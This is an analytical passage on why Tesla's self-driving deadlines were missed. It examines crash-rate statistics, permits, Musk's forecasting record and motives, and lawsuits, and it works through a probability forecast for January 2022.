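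By contrast, an update could make a million customers' cars driverless overnight. If each drives 30 miles a day and the software is ten times as deadly as a human driver, about three people would die every day while the company works out what is wrong. The faster a company can release the software, the more it has to know beforehand. Tesla accepted this in practice when it started in Austin with a few cars and safety monitors aboard. Musk's dates from 2021 to 2023 left no time for such a stage.

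### Tesla's quarterly safety figures

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates in 2018. For the last quarter of 2021, it reported one crash per 4.31 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one per 484,000 miles for all American drivers. On those figures, a Tesla on Autopilot is about nine times as safe.

Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure covers every crash reported to the police. NHTSA later estimated that only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. Applying that share to the national figure reduces Tesla's advantage from nine times to about 1.6 times.

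The comparison also mixes different roads. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose every driver crashes once per million miles on highways and four times per million in town. Someone who does 90% of her driving on highways will have 1.3 crashes per million miles, and someone who does 30% there will have 3.1. The first driver looks more than twice as safe, although both drive equally well. Time of day matters too. Awan (2026) illustrates this in *Waymo research* by contrasting a Tuesday morning commute with a downtown street at two o'clock on a weekend morning.

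Finally, Tesla owners tend to be older and richer than the average driver, and their cars are newer. The two benchmarks in the insurance study of Waymo imply that drivers of the newest cars make roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. That effect is much smaller than the effect of counting different crashes.

The same correction removes FSD Beta's advantage in 2022. FSD Beta had 0.31 crashes per million miles, while the average driver's corrected rate is 0.28, which is 18% of 1.53. If Tesla counted FSD crashes as it counted Autopilot crashes, FSD with an attentive owner was about as safe as an ordinary driver. This comparison may be a little unfair to FSD because city driving is harder than average, but the corrected figures are nowhere near a fivefold improvement.

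The safety studies Tesla published in 2026 are better because they compare supervised FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves. This removes most of the difference in cars and some of the difference in drivers. But owners still choose when to switch FSD on, and they probably choose easier conditions.

### What billions of supervised miles can show

In his July 2016 plan for Tesla, Musk expected worldwide regulatory approval to take something like 6 billion miles. Tesla's fleet was then recording about 3 million miles a day, mostly on Autopilot, a rate that would have reached 6 billion around the beginning of 2022. FSD Beta alone had covered about 60 million miles by the end of 2022, or 1% of the threshold. At its April 2023 rate of a million miles a day, it would have needed 16 years to cover the full distance. In January 2026 Musk raised the figure, saying that safe unsupervised driving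 needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data.

Those numbers are about as large as RAND's, but they are a different kind of evidence. RAND's figures are for miles driven by the system that will go on the road, whereas results from supervised miles, like the crash rates for FSD Beta, also depend on the driver. Five billion supervised miles could produce the same figures whether the software alone was nearly ready or hopeless.

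Supervised driving can still produce evidence about the software alone if engineers simulate what the car would have done without each takeover. Suppose a critical takeover happens every 1,950 miles, the volunteers' figure for version 14. If one in a hundred of those takeovers prevented a crash, the software alone would crash once every 195,000 miles, more than twice as often as the average American driver. If one in a thousand did, it would crash once every 1.95 million miles, just over a quarter as often as the average driver.

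The whole case therefore depends on that fraction, which Tesla has not published. The simulation could also miss failures that a driver prevented by slowing down before the car made a visible mistake.

Software updates make the count harder still, because the 3/r rule assumes a constant failure rate throughout the test and Tesla releases a new version every few weeks. Evidence from an old version applies to a new one only if the new one is at least as good in every respect, and version 14.3.2 was worse than its predecessor in some respects.

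### The robotaxi crash reports

Tesla's taxis provide a more direct test, because Tesla must report their crashes to NHTSA. In January 2026 Electrek estimated from those reports and Tesla's mileage that the Austin fleet had crashed about once every 55,000 miles. That would be nine times the human rate of police-reported crashes.

The federal reports include scrapes that few drivers would report, so that comparison is unfair to Tesla, much as Tesla's own reports are unfair to everyone else. IIHS judged that only 22% of the crashes it examined, involving several companies, were serious enough to report to the police. Applying that share to Tesla gives one such crash per 250,000 miles, almost exactly the rate of human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates. The estimate rests on a handful of crashes, so the true figure could easily be half or double. The 22% is also probably too low for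 Tesla, because most of the crashes IIHS studied happened under older rules that required companies to report more trivial crashes. The Austin cars also had employees aboard who could stop them. On this evidence, Tesla's taxis in 2025 were at best about as safe as human drivers, even with supervision.

Tesla has since driven up to 3.3 million miles without an employee aboard. Over that distance, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 13 police-reportable crashes, and Waymo's cars about four. The gap is large enough that Tesla could now show whether its taxis crash about as often as human drivers or as Waymo's cars. It would have to publish its driverless miles by city and let outsiders read what happened in each crash. However, it asked NHTSA to keep the descriptions in its first reports confidential. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes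 its driverless mileage.

### California's permits

Musk often said his dates were subject to regulatory approval. Whether approval could have delayed them depends on what the law required and what Tesla had asked for.

California has the strictest rules of the states where Tesla operates. Its DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it.

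| Agency | Permit | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Testing with a driver | Tests with a trained employee at the wheel |
| DMV | Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel |
| DMV | Deployment | Public use, including in customers' cars |
| Utilities commission | Pilot, with or without a driver | Passengers, but no fares |
| Utilities commission | Deployment, with or without a driver | Paid rides |

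Tesla has held the first of these permits since about 2015. It reported 562 miles of autonomous testing in the state between 2016 and 2019 and none in the following six years. Waymo reported more than 13 million miles before it could charge for driverless rides. Tesla's engineers were driving many more miles with FSD than the company reported. Electrek noted in 2021 that Tesla avoided the reporting rules by classing the system as driver assistance and testing autonomous features on private roads or in other states.

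By early 2026 Tesla had not applied to test or deploy driverless cars in California. In November 2024 it applied for a charter permit, the kind a limousine company needs, and received it in March 2025. That permit lets Tesla employees drive passengers around the Bay Area but does not cover automated driving.

The permits also take time. Cruise received its driverless testing permit in October 2020, the DMV's deployment permit 11 months later, and permission to charge for driverless rides in June 2022, 20 months after the testing permit. Waymo took 58 months to get from its driverless testing permit to permission to charge. In January 2021, Tesla promised that customers' cars would drive themselves that year. Even if it got from testing permit to deployment permit as fast as Cruise, Tesla needed a driverless testing permit that month to keep the promise legally in California, and it had not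 applied for one.

Carmakers can get these permits, as Mercedes-Benz did in June 2023, when the DMV allowed it to deploy its Level 3 traffic-jam feature in customers' cars. In its December 2020 letter, Tesla put validation before permits, so approval could not be the obstacle until validation was finished.

### Texas and the federal rules

Texas required far less. A 2017 law let companies run cars without a driver if the cars could obey traffic law, recorded data and carried insurance, and it stopped cities from adding their own rules. No agency had to approve the cars first. Since May 2026 a newer law has required companies to get state authorisation, but it relies largely on their own statements that their vehicles meet the requirements. Florida and Arizona also allowed driverless cars without a long approval process.

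Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas and then opened a factory there in 2022. If its software had been ready, it could have started a driverless service on the surrounding streets within weeks, while it waited for permission in California. It eventually started one on those streets in 2026.

Federal law didn't prohibit customers' cars from driving themselves either. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no standard forbids software from driving a car that has ordinary controls. NHTSA can investigate a system and order a recall, but it doesn't license the system beforehand.

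The rules are harder to meet for a car without a steering wheel or pedals, because many of the standards assume that a driver needs them. A manufacturer whose car can't meet a standard may ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. GM asked for one in 2018 for a Cruise car without a steering wheel and never received it. The limit was a risk for the purpose-built robotaxi that Musk announced in April 2022. At 5,000 cars a week, a year's exemption would have covered only half a week of production.

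Tesla avoided the limit by certifying that the Cybercab meets existing standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification in September 2026, on the day paid rides began. If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla may have to stop production or recall the cars.

Tesla nevertheless wants to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that buyers won't be able to use them until unsupervised software arrives. Owners of ordinary Teslas can drive their cars while they wait for it.

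### Whether regulators were the limit

In the United States, regulators did not delay any of the dates that Musk set for 2021 to 2023. Tesla had no finished driverless system to submit and no application pending in California, the state that required one. Several other states would have let it start without approval. If the software had been ready, California's permits would have delayed Tesla, probably by a year or more. In Europe, authorities must approve even a supervised system before a carmaker can sell it.

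The same test applies to Tesla's second-quarter 2027 date for customers' cars. Texas and Florida allow driverless cars, so there Tesla mainly needs to finish and validate the software. In the Bay Area it would also need the DMV's deployment permit. Tesla has not yet begun driverless testing there, so at Cruise's pace it would not have the permit by June.

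## Weighing the speaker's record, motives and legal exposure

Regulators did not hold Tesla back, which leaves the question of why Musk kept naming dates that the company could not meet. He may have been sincere but too optimistic. He and Tesla may have gained so much from an early date that its accuracy mattered less. Or perhaps nobody could have judged in advance how hard self-driving would be.

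The reason earlier dates were missed affects how to treat the next one. If the speaker is consistently optimistic, a reader can correct for that by assuming a later date. If the speaker announces a date for advantage, it may carry almost no information. If nobody can estimate how hard the problem is, an honest forecast is a wide range rather than a single year. Each explanation also predicts something different about the speaker's record.

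| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Sincere optimism | The speaker is late on other things too, and his private plans match his public dates |
| Advantage | Private estimates are later than public ones, and the figures that would test the date stay private |
| A problem nobody could size | Informed outsiders make the same mistake at the same time, and some forecasts turn out too late as well as too early |

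### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has usually run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. They thought forecasters base estimates on the steps of their own plan and neglect how long comparable projects took.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied 37 students who were finishing a thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada. On average, the students predicted they would submit in 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Only 29.7% met their own date. When asked for a date that assumed everything went as badly as possible, they gave an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even that. The predictions were still informative, since students who named later dates tended to finish later.

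In another of their experiments, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment. Some received no reminder of their past work. Others first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The rest did the same, then wrote a plausible story in which they finished this assignment at their usual time.

| Group | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by the predicted time |
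|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Remembering past experience barely improved predictions, but applying it removed the bias because predictions were now too late as well as too early. The typical prediction was still off by about two days.

Musk resembles the students who recalled their record but did not apply it. In July 2021 an owner teased him about a beta that was always two weeks away. He replied that he had not expected self-driving to be so hard, "but the difficulty is obvious in retrospect" (Electrek, 2021). Two years later he called himself "the boy who cried FSD", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Owners Waiting for Self-Driving Could Get Some Company* (2023), and then forecast software that would drive better than a human by December. The Autopian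 (2023) counted 2023 as the tenth year in which he had promised full autonomy for the same year or the next. By then his January 2021 promise of success in eleven months was still unmet after nearly 30, which gave no basis for expecting success in another five.

An ordinary planning fallacy is still too small to explain how far off Tesla's dates were. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. The same error would have stretched Musk's eleven months to 18, and customers' cars would have driven themselves by about July 2022. By December 2026 the wait was more than six times his estimate. The students were also doing a familiar kind of work, while Musk was promising something nobody had ever built.

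Buehler and colleagues found that people guessed too late when they predicted somebody else's finishing time, the opposite of the error people made about their own. An outsider who has watched Musk miss ten dates could easily guess too late about the next one.

### Musk's dates for factories and products

If Musk is simply an optimist, his other dates should have slipped too. Hudson Labs (2026), an investment-research company, lists 151 dated predictions he made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026 and scores them, often against Tesla's own reports and filings. The first 47 run to January 2022, so nearly all of their deadlines have passed. Of these, 42 remain after excluding three that have no score yet and two that concern only the launch of FSD's monthly subscription.

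| Subject | Predictions scored | Kept by the deadline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving and robotaxis | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Everything else | 31 | 7 | 23% |

The self-driving prediction that he kept was for the first release of FSD Beta, which he announced eight days ahead.

The gap between 9% and 23% is weak evidence, because with so few predictions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide nearly a third of the time. Some of the misses outside self-driving were also tiny. Tesla delivered 499,550 cars in 2020, after Musk had said it should comfortably exceed 500,000, and the refreshed Model S arrived ten days late. Other misses had nothing to do with timing. Tesla had promised a Cybertruck pickup for $39,900, but the cheapest one cost $60,990 when deliveries began.

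The self-driving predictions differ much more from the others in the length of their delays. Ten of the missed predictions outside self-driving were for events that happened later, such as the opening of the Berlin factory. Their median delay was about five months, although three of the ten concern the same investor event. The longest delay was 23 months, for the Cybertruck. Driverless taxis came 61 months after their deadline, the end of 2020, and the other promised self-driving features have not yet reached customers.

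Musk's forecasts were sometimes too cautious. He expected Model Y production to begin by the summer of 2020, but it began that January. He expected deliveries to grow by more than 50% in 2021, and they grew by 87%. He tended to be months too optimistic about cars and factories, which Tesla already knew how to build, and years too optimistic about software that did not yet exist. That pattern fits an optimist who also misjudged an unfamiliar problem.

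An early date for a factory can also please investors, so self-interest remains a possible motive. Hudson Labs counts each revised date as a new prediction, so one event that Tesla postponed repeatedly produces several misses.

### What Tesla and Musk stood to gain

Tesla's most direct gain from the forecasts was in the price of FSD, which it raised to $12,000 in January 2022, the month of Musk's first forecast for that year, and to $15,000 in September, shortly after his speech in Norway. But Musk named dates so often that some were bound to fall near a price rise, so the timing is weak evidence of a motive.

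The supervised software alone could hardly justify the $15,000 price in 2022, so anyone who paid it was largely paying for the promise of self-driving. Electrek (2026) gives the subscription price as $99 a month. At that rate, $15,000 would have bought more than twelve years of subscription, which is longer than most people keep a new car, and even the last purchase price of $8,000 would have bought almost seven years.

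Tesla could not count all of that money as revenue straight away, because accounting rules make a company hold back part of a payment as "deferred revenue" until it delivers what the customer bought. An early date could therefore bring in cash, but Tesla could report the deferred part as revenue only after a release. Tesla recognised $324 million of deferred revenue in the last quarter of 2022, when it opened the beta to every North American buyer. Fortune (2023) called this by far the most ever.

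Tesla expected to recognise $639 million of deferred revenue in 2023, its lowest projection in almost four years. Part of the fall probably reflects the large amount it had recognised just before. But Musk was telling investors that the cars might drive themselves that year, which would have let Tesla recognise much more. Companies prepare such projections for regulators, and lawyers and auditors read them. This one shows no sign that Tesla expected a breakthrough. That April, Jeffrey Osborne, who followed Tesla for the investment bank Cowen, listed Musk's assumptions about FSD and wrote, "We question all of these assumptions."

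Tesla's share price mattered far more than its FSD revenue. In July 2023 Musk played down Tesla's shrinking profit margins and said autonomy would "make all of these numbers look silly". Gizmodo (2023) reported that the shares fell nearly 10% the next day, to about $263. Tesla had about 3.2 billion shares, so the fall cut its market value by roughly $90 billion, or 140 times the deferred revenue it expected to recognise that year. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him saying that anyone who doubted Tesla would solve autonomy "should not be an investor in the company".

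It is hard to measure how much Musk's dates added to Tesla's share price. Economists usually try an event study, which compares a share's movement after an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. But Musk made six of his nine dated forecasts from 2021 to 2023 on earnings calls, when investors were also learning about profits, prices and production. The July 2023 fall shows only that repeating the promise did not outweigh bad news about margins. His remarks on CNBC and at the Shanghai conference would be cleaner tests, but investors had heard the promise so often by then that repeating it should have moved the price very little.

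Musk also had a personal stake in Tesla's share price. Shareholders who sued him said he received about $39.4 billion from selling Tesla shares between February 2019 and February 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2024). Their lawyers argued that he needed a high share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*).

Research on large construction projects gives some reason to take motive seriously. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates were systematically too low. They blamed "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". Flyvbjerg defended this in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), arguing that the underestimation had persisted for 70 years and that honest forecasters would have noticed and corrected it in that time. A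 critic could make the same argument about Musk's ten years of "this year" and "next year".

A speaker's motive and record of missed dates are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they look, because the Waterloo students gained nothing from early dates, knew their own records and still did not learn from them. Selection can also produce optimistic forecasts. If officials approve the projects that look cheapest, the ones built will be those with the most hopeful estimates, even when every estimator is honest. Similarly, the founder with the earliest date tends to get the most attention.

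Flyvbjerg's later *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) offers a more useful rule. It attributes errors in small projects mainly to psychology, and errors in large projects that matter to top management mainly to politics, with psychology likely playing a part too.

Tesla's record fits that mixture. Musk was extrapolating from a real rate of improvement and was late on most other things, which suggests optimism. But Tesla kept its intervention figures private and was more cautious in its filings than Musk was in his own statements. An executive can believe a date and still have little reason to examine it closely when it is so profitable.

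### What anyone could have known

In October 2016, developers had a good excuse for setting deadlines they would miss, because nobody could tell how hard the problem was. Ford, BMW and Lyft made comparable promises that year, and each had engineers who knew the subject. The excuse was much weaker by January 2021, when Musk said he was highly confident about that year. Eight of the thirteen launch deadlines in the comparison with other developers had passed, and the developers had missed all eight. Ford had also publicly scaled back its promise. Two months after Musk's statement, Tesla's own engineers gave California a less hopeful account than his.

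The errors were also all on the optimistic side. If the difficulty had merely been unknown, some developers should have finished sooner than they expected, but none of the thirteen did, and neither did Tesla. When everyone underestimates a problem, an outsider can allow for that without knowing exactly how hard the problem is.

Musk did have informed supporters. In July 2023, when drivers had covered 300 million miles with FSD Beta, WardsAuto asked whether people were underestimating him again. Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas was about to publish a high estimate of Dojo's value. But someone could believe that Tesla's fleet gave it a real advantage and that it would eventually succeed, without believing it would do so by December.

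Insiders' behaviour is another possible but ambiguous clue. Karpathy resigned as Tesla's head of AI in July 2022, halfway through a year in which Musk expected to finish Full Self-Driving. Fortune (2022) noted that he gave no reason and that his exit was not necessarily a sign of major problems. Engineers leave jobs for many reasons, so a resignation like this should only slightly change an estimate of whether a deadline will be met.

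### How the courts treated the dates

Under US securities law, shareholders who sue over a forecast that proved wrong must show that it was false or misleading when made, and that the speaker knew this or was extremely reckless. Tesla had already benefited from that standard in March 2019, when a federal judge dismissed, for the second time, a shareholder suit over its statements about Model 3 production (Kelleher, 2019, *Federal Judge Dismisses Tesla Shareholders' Lawsuit on Model 3 Production*).

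The shareholder suit over self-driving covered statements from 2019 to 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed it on 30 September 2024, treating many of the statements as "corporate puffery", exaggeration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024) adds that she found some statements to be about future plans and others not necessarily false. She let the shareholders amend their complaint, but the new version failed too, and they appealed.

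The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit on 2 December 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The judges considered at least four of the eight statements about timing to be plainly opinions. An opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it, and it can mislead if he leaves out important facts about its basis. The judges found that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Musk did not honestly believe his dates. Tesla's letters to the California DMV did not help the shareholders, because Tesla had never told the department that the timeline was impossible.

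The judges also found too little evidence of intent. Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology might progress more slowly than planned. Musk's share sales were weak evidence of motive because he sold after the disclosures that the shareholders said revealed the truth, and his need for cash to buy Twitter was an innocent explanation.

The ruling does not establish that Musk was sincere, because the case ended at the complaint, before the shareholders could demand internal emails or question him under oath. The judges also left open whether an earlier settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, deprived Tesla of the legal protection for forecasts. The decision sets no precedent. The panel declined to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

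Another group of investors has since sued over Tesla's self-driving claims. In April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss that suit too, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

Courts may be stricter about technical claims. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Tesla ruling with a March 2025 decision about GM's Cruise, and warns that technical jargon can count against the company that uses it. That makes sense, because "Level 4" has a published definition, unlike "full self-driving this year". Vague dates carry little legal risk, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a chief executive little reason to make them accurate. Tesla's written warnings, which investors could read at the time, were a better guide than Musk's dates.

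### Owners and the hardware claim

Car buyers sued separately in September 2022. The lead plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, had paid $8,000 in early 2017 for Enhanced Autopilot and FSD. Musk had promised a cross-country drive by the end of 2017, so LoSavio assumed his own software would arrive within a year or two.

The court dismissed the owners' warranty claims in 2024 but let their fraud and negligence claims continue. Those claims rest on the cross-country promise and Tesla's statement that every car had the hardware for full self-driving.

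In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed many California buyers to sue Tesla together as a class, though those who bought after May 2017 were included only if they had opted out of its arbitration agreement. She had to decide whether nearly all of them had seen the same statement. According to her order in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the hardware claim was on Tesla's Autopilot page from October 2016 to August 2024. Since the claim was up for so long and Tesla sells its cars only directly, Lin inferred that almost anyone spending thousands on FSD would have read it. The owners could not sue as a class over the cross-country promise, because Musk's 2017 Twitter post repeating it drew only about 300 responses and his 2019 post about 2,000.

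Tesla took the hardware claim off that page two months before Musk first acknowledged that HW3 might not be safe enough without supervision, so checking the website would have given an earlier warning than listening to the earnings calls.

On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned Lin's order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before paying. They did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the case continues. The owners have since asked the full court to hear the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Without a class, each owner would have to sue over a few thousand dollars, which few people will do even with a strong case.

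### The California advertising case and suits abroad

A regulator doesn't have to prove what each buyer saw. In the California DMV's advertising case, an administrative law judge heard five days of evidence in July 2025. That November the judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV accepted that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names, but softened the penalty by putting the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla complied by February 2026 and kept both licences.

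The DMV's decision covers Tesla's product names and written advertising, not Musk's dates, and it gives no refunds. Tesla is now trying to overturn it in court. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV showed no evidence that buyers were actually confused, and that buyers cannot purchase or use the features without seeing warnings that the features need supervision. Those warnings help Tesla's case, but they also contradict the name "Full Self-Driving". The same report mentions a $243 million judgment against Tesla over a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot switched on, but that case concerned responsibility for the crash and does not bear on Musk's dates.

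Owners elsewhere are also basing legal action on the hardware claim. In Australia, the law firm JGA Saddler filed a class action in February 2025 that combines it with complaints about sudden braking and battery range. In Austria, two law firms represent hundreds of owners and were still preparing a suit on 20 November 2026, according to trend's *Tesla droht Klage in Österreich* (2026). They plan to argue that the product is defective and that owners signed their contracts under a mistaken belief, and to seek damages. They think owners who never bought FSD may also have a claim, because Tesla advertised their cars as having the hardware. Musk has since said that HW3 is not powerful enough, which gives the Austrian lawyers evidence that the Californian owners lacked when they sued in 2022.

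## Setting your own date

Readers who distrust an announced date still need a date to plan around, so the last step is to make a forecast. January 2022 is a good month to practise on. Musk had just told investors he would be "shocked" if Tesla did not achieve full self-driving, safer than a human, within the year. A careful outsider could have estimated Tesla's odds from public information alone.

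Setting a date starts with defining the event, which here is that Tesla customers in at least one US state can let their cars drive unsupervised by 31 December 2022. This is easier to meet than Musk's promise, because one state is enough and nobody has to prove that the cars drive better than humans. A definition that accepted Tesla's crash figures for supervised cars would be useless, because Tesla could have claimed success on any day of the year.

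### Starting from the record

Musk had set deadlines for the end of 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Tesla had missed all five. By Laplace's rule, the chance of meeting the next deadline was (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or about 14%.

The rule suits cases like a machine stamping out parts, where each part is a fresh trial with the same chance of a defect. Musk's five deadlines were all for one event, and he missed each because the same software was unfinished. The rule's answer therefore depends on how many deadlines he named. A new deadline every month for five years would give 1/62, under 2%, while a single deadline would give 1/3, even though the software would be equally far from ready in both cases. The chance may also change from year to year. It may rise as engineers finish more of the work, or fall if the misses reveal a problem much bigger than anyone thought.

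Counting time instead of announcements avoids the first difficulty. If a project has run for T years without finishing, a rough estimate of its chance of finishing within the next t years is t ÷ (T + t). Tesla had been selling the package for 5.3 years by the January 2022 call, and 0.93 years remained until the deadline, which gives 15%. Eleven of the thirteen launch promises from other developers had come due by then, and none had been kept on time, so Laplace's rule gives a lower figure of 1/13, or 8%. These estimates are close enough that 14% is a reasonable place to start.

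### Adjusting for what was known in January 2022

A probability of 14% is the same as odds of 1 to 6. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster divides how likely it would be if a driverless release were less than a year away by how likely it would be otherwise, then multiplies the odds by that ratio. The ratios below are judgements, and another forecaster would choose somewhat different ones.

| Evidence in January 2022 | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
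|---|---|---|---|
| Five missed deadlines | | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Hardware: one hardware claim had already failed, and the software had spilled onto HW3's backup chip | 2/3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Software: Tesla's engineers wanted at least a million miles per driver interaction, and testers still took over often | 1/5 | 1 to 45 | 2% |
| Proof: Tesla had not applied for a driverless permit in California | 1/2 | 1 to 90 | 1% |
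| Fleet: the beta had grown from about 2,000 cars to nearly 60,000 in a quarter | 3/2 | 1 to 60 | 2% |

The software is the strongest reason to doubt the date. The volunteers' figure of 128 miles between critical disengagements describes a version that Tesla released later in 2022, so it can't be used here. But the California DMV's memo, which gives the engineers' threshold of a million miles, had been public since May 2021. Even if a tester had needed to intervene only once in 1,000 miles, which would have been extraordinary, that distance would still have had to double ten times to reach the threshold, or once every 34 days until the end of the year.

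The best precedent for proof was Waymo, which took almost three years to go from its first tests with nobody at the wheel to a service open to the public. Tesla had no permit to begin such tests in its home market. The ratio is only 1/2 because a company with unready software would not apply for permits anyway, so this evidence partly overlaps with the evidence from the software.

The table leaves out Musk's confidence because it could not help predict whether Tesla would succeed that year. He had been "highly confident" a year earlier and was wrong, and the planning fallacy makes sincere people confident too.

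The result is about 2%. A forecaster who trusts each of these judgements only half as much can replace every ratio with its square root, which gives 5%. Either way, someone paying $12,000 for FSD that month should have valued it as driver assistance and considered self-driving within the year very unlikely.

The time-based rule also gives a date, because its median wait equals the time already elapsed. In January 2022, that date was about May 2027. This falls in the quarter Tesla now names for customers' cars, but the match is mostly luck. The rule's 90% range ran from May 2022 to about 2122. A forecaster can infer from a record of failure that next year is unlikely, but can infer very little about which later year is likely.

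### Optimists outside the car industry

Many people who weren't selling cars have forecast self-driving too early. Jain and colleagues collected examples to explain their paper's subtitle, which asks why self-driving is always five years away. Sergey Brin of Google predicted in 2012 that it was five years away, and Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, predicted in 2015 that it was four years away. In 2019 Waymo was carrying a small group of trial riders around the Phoenix suburbs, some of them without a safety driver.

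Industry forecasts slipped in the same way. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that executives who answered a McKinsey survey in 2021 thought Level 4 highway driving could arrive in Europe by 2025 and urban robotaxis by 2030. When McKinsey repeated the survey in 2023, the expected dates were two or three years later, so the expected wait was at least as long as it had been in 2021.

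Duboz and colleagues also cite a review that found that, as of September 2022, no earlier prediction about Levels 3 to 5 had come true. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's Phoenix service, which had by then been open to everyone for almost two years, unless the review counted only cars that people could buy. The review found companies and investors more optimistic than policymakers and researchers. Studies published before 2019 were more optimistic than later ones.

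### Pessimists were wrong too

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every January since. Most of his dates are given as "no earlier than", which suits a sceptic because it lets him say by how much, at minimum, he thinks the optimists are wrong.

Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours would open in a major US city no earlier than 2021. Waymo opened in greater Phoenix in October 2020, so he was off by a few months at most. He predicted similar services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026. He also thought that no service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a restricted area, before 2032, but Waymo was selling such rides in San Francisco in 2023.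 Brooks has objected that remote staff still help these cars when they get stuck. That is a fair point about the technology, but passengers would still see the ride as a driverless taxi.

A more extreme case is *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, published on 31 December 2024 by Paul Perrone, who runs a company that automates vehicles. Perrone (2024) estimated how long it would take for car computers to become fast enough, for developers to drive enough test miles, and for companies to get vehicles through production and approval. He put paid robotaxi service in 2051 and broad use in 2081. For consumer cars, he gave 2054 and 2067. He did not expect driverless trucks to enter paid service until 2138.

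His dates depend heavily on a few assumptions:

- He supposed that a robotaxi's planning work doubles with each extra road user, up to 55 of them. Even after cutting the total by 99%, he found that today's car computers were 21 years short. But he credited those computers with 10 trillion operations a second, when Tesla's HW3 had been doing 144 trillion since 2019.
- He assumed that failures become rarer as a power of the miles driven, with an exponent of 0.4. A robotaxi then needs 57 billion miles of real and simulated testing. With an exponent of 0.5, which he also considers plausible, it needs 400 million, and his date for broad use moves from 2081 to 2051.

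Perrone knew that Waymo was already charging for driverless rides, but he did not count them as full revenue service because Waymo relied on remote operators and kept to limited areas. He conceded that the trucking result might mean the model was too conservative, and Aurora's trucks began driverless runs in Texas four months later. His model is still useful because it shows that a small change in the assumed rate of learning can move a date by decades.

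Duboz and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, gave three scenarios instead of one date, based on published forecasts, interviews with seven experts and a standard model of how new products spread. Level 4 reaches 1% of new cars in Europe in 2030, 2035 or 2040, depending on the scenario. Level 5 reaches 1% in 2035 or 2045, or not by 2050. Five of the experts thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050. The main scenario also had Level 3 at 1% of new cars in 2025. That looks too early, since Mercedes-Benz stopped selling its Level 3 feature in January 2026. One of the experts had warned that even Level 3 would not reach 1% before 2030.

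| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | Self-driving cars in about 2019 | Public service in one area from October 2020 | Too early |
| Brooks, 2018 | Ten major US cities, not before 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | None |
| Brooks, 2018 | Free choice of pick-up point, not before 2032 | San Francisco, 2023 | At least eight years too late |
| McKinsey's respondents, 2021 | Level 4 highway driving in Europe by 2025 | No carmaker sold it | Too early |
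| Perrone, 2024 | Paid robotaxi service in 2051 | Waymo gives over 500,000 rides a week | Decades too late, unless remote help disqualifies it |
| Duboz and colleagues, 2025 | Level 4 in 1% of new European cars, 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due | Open |

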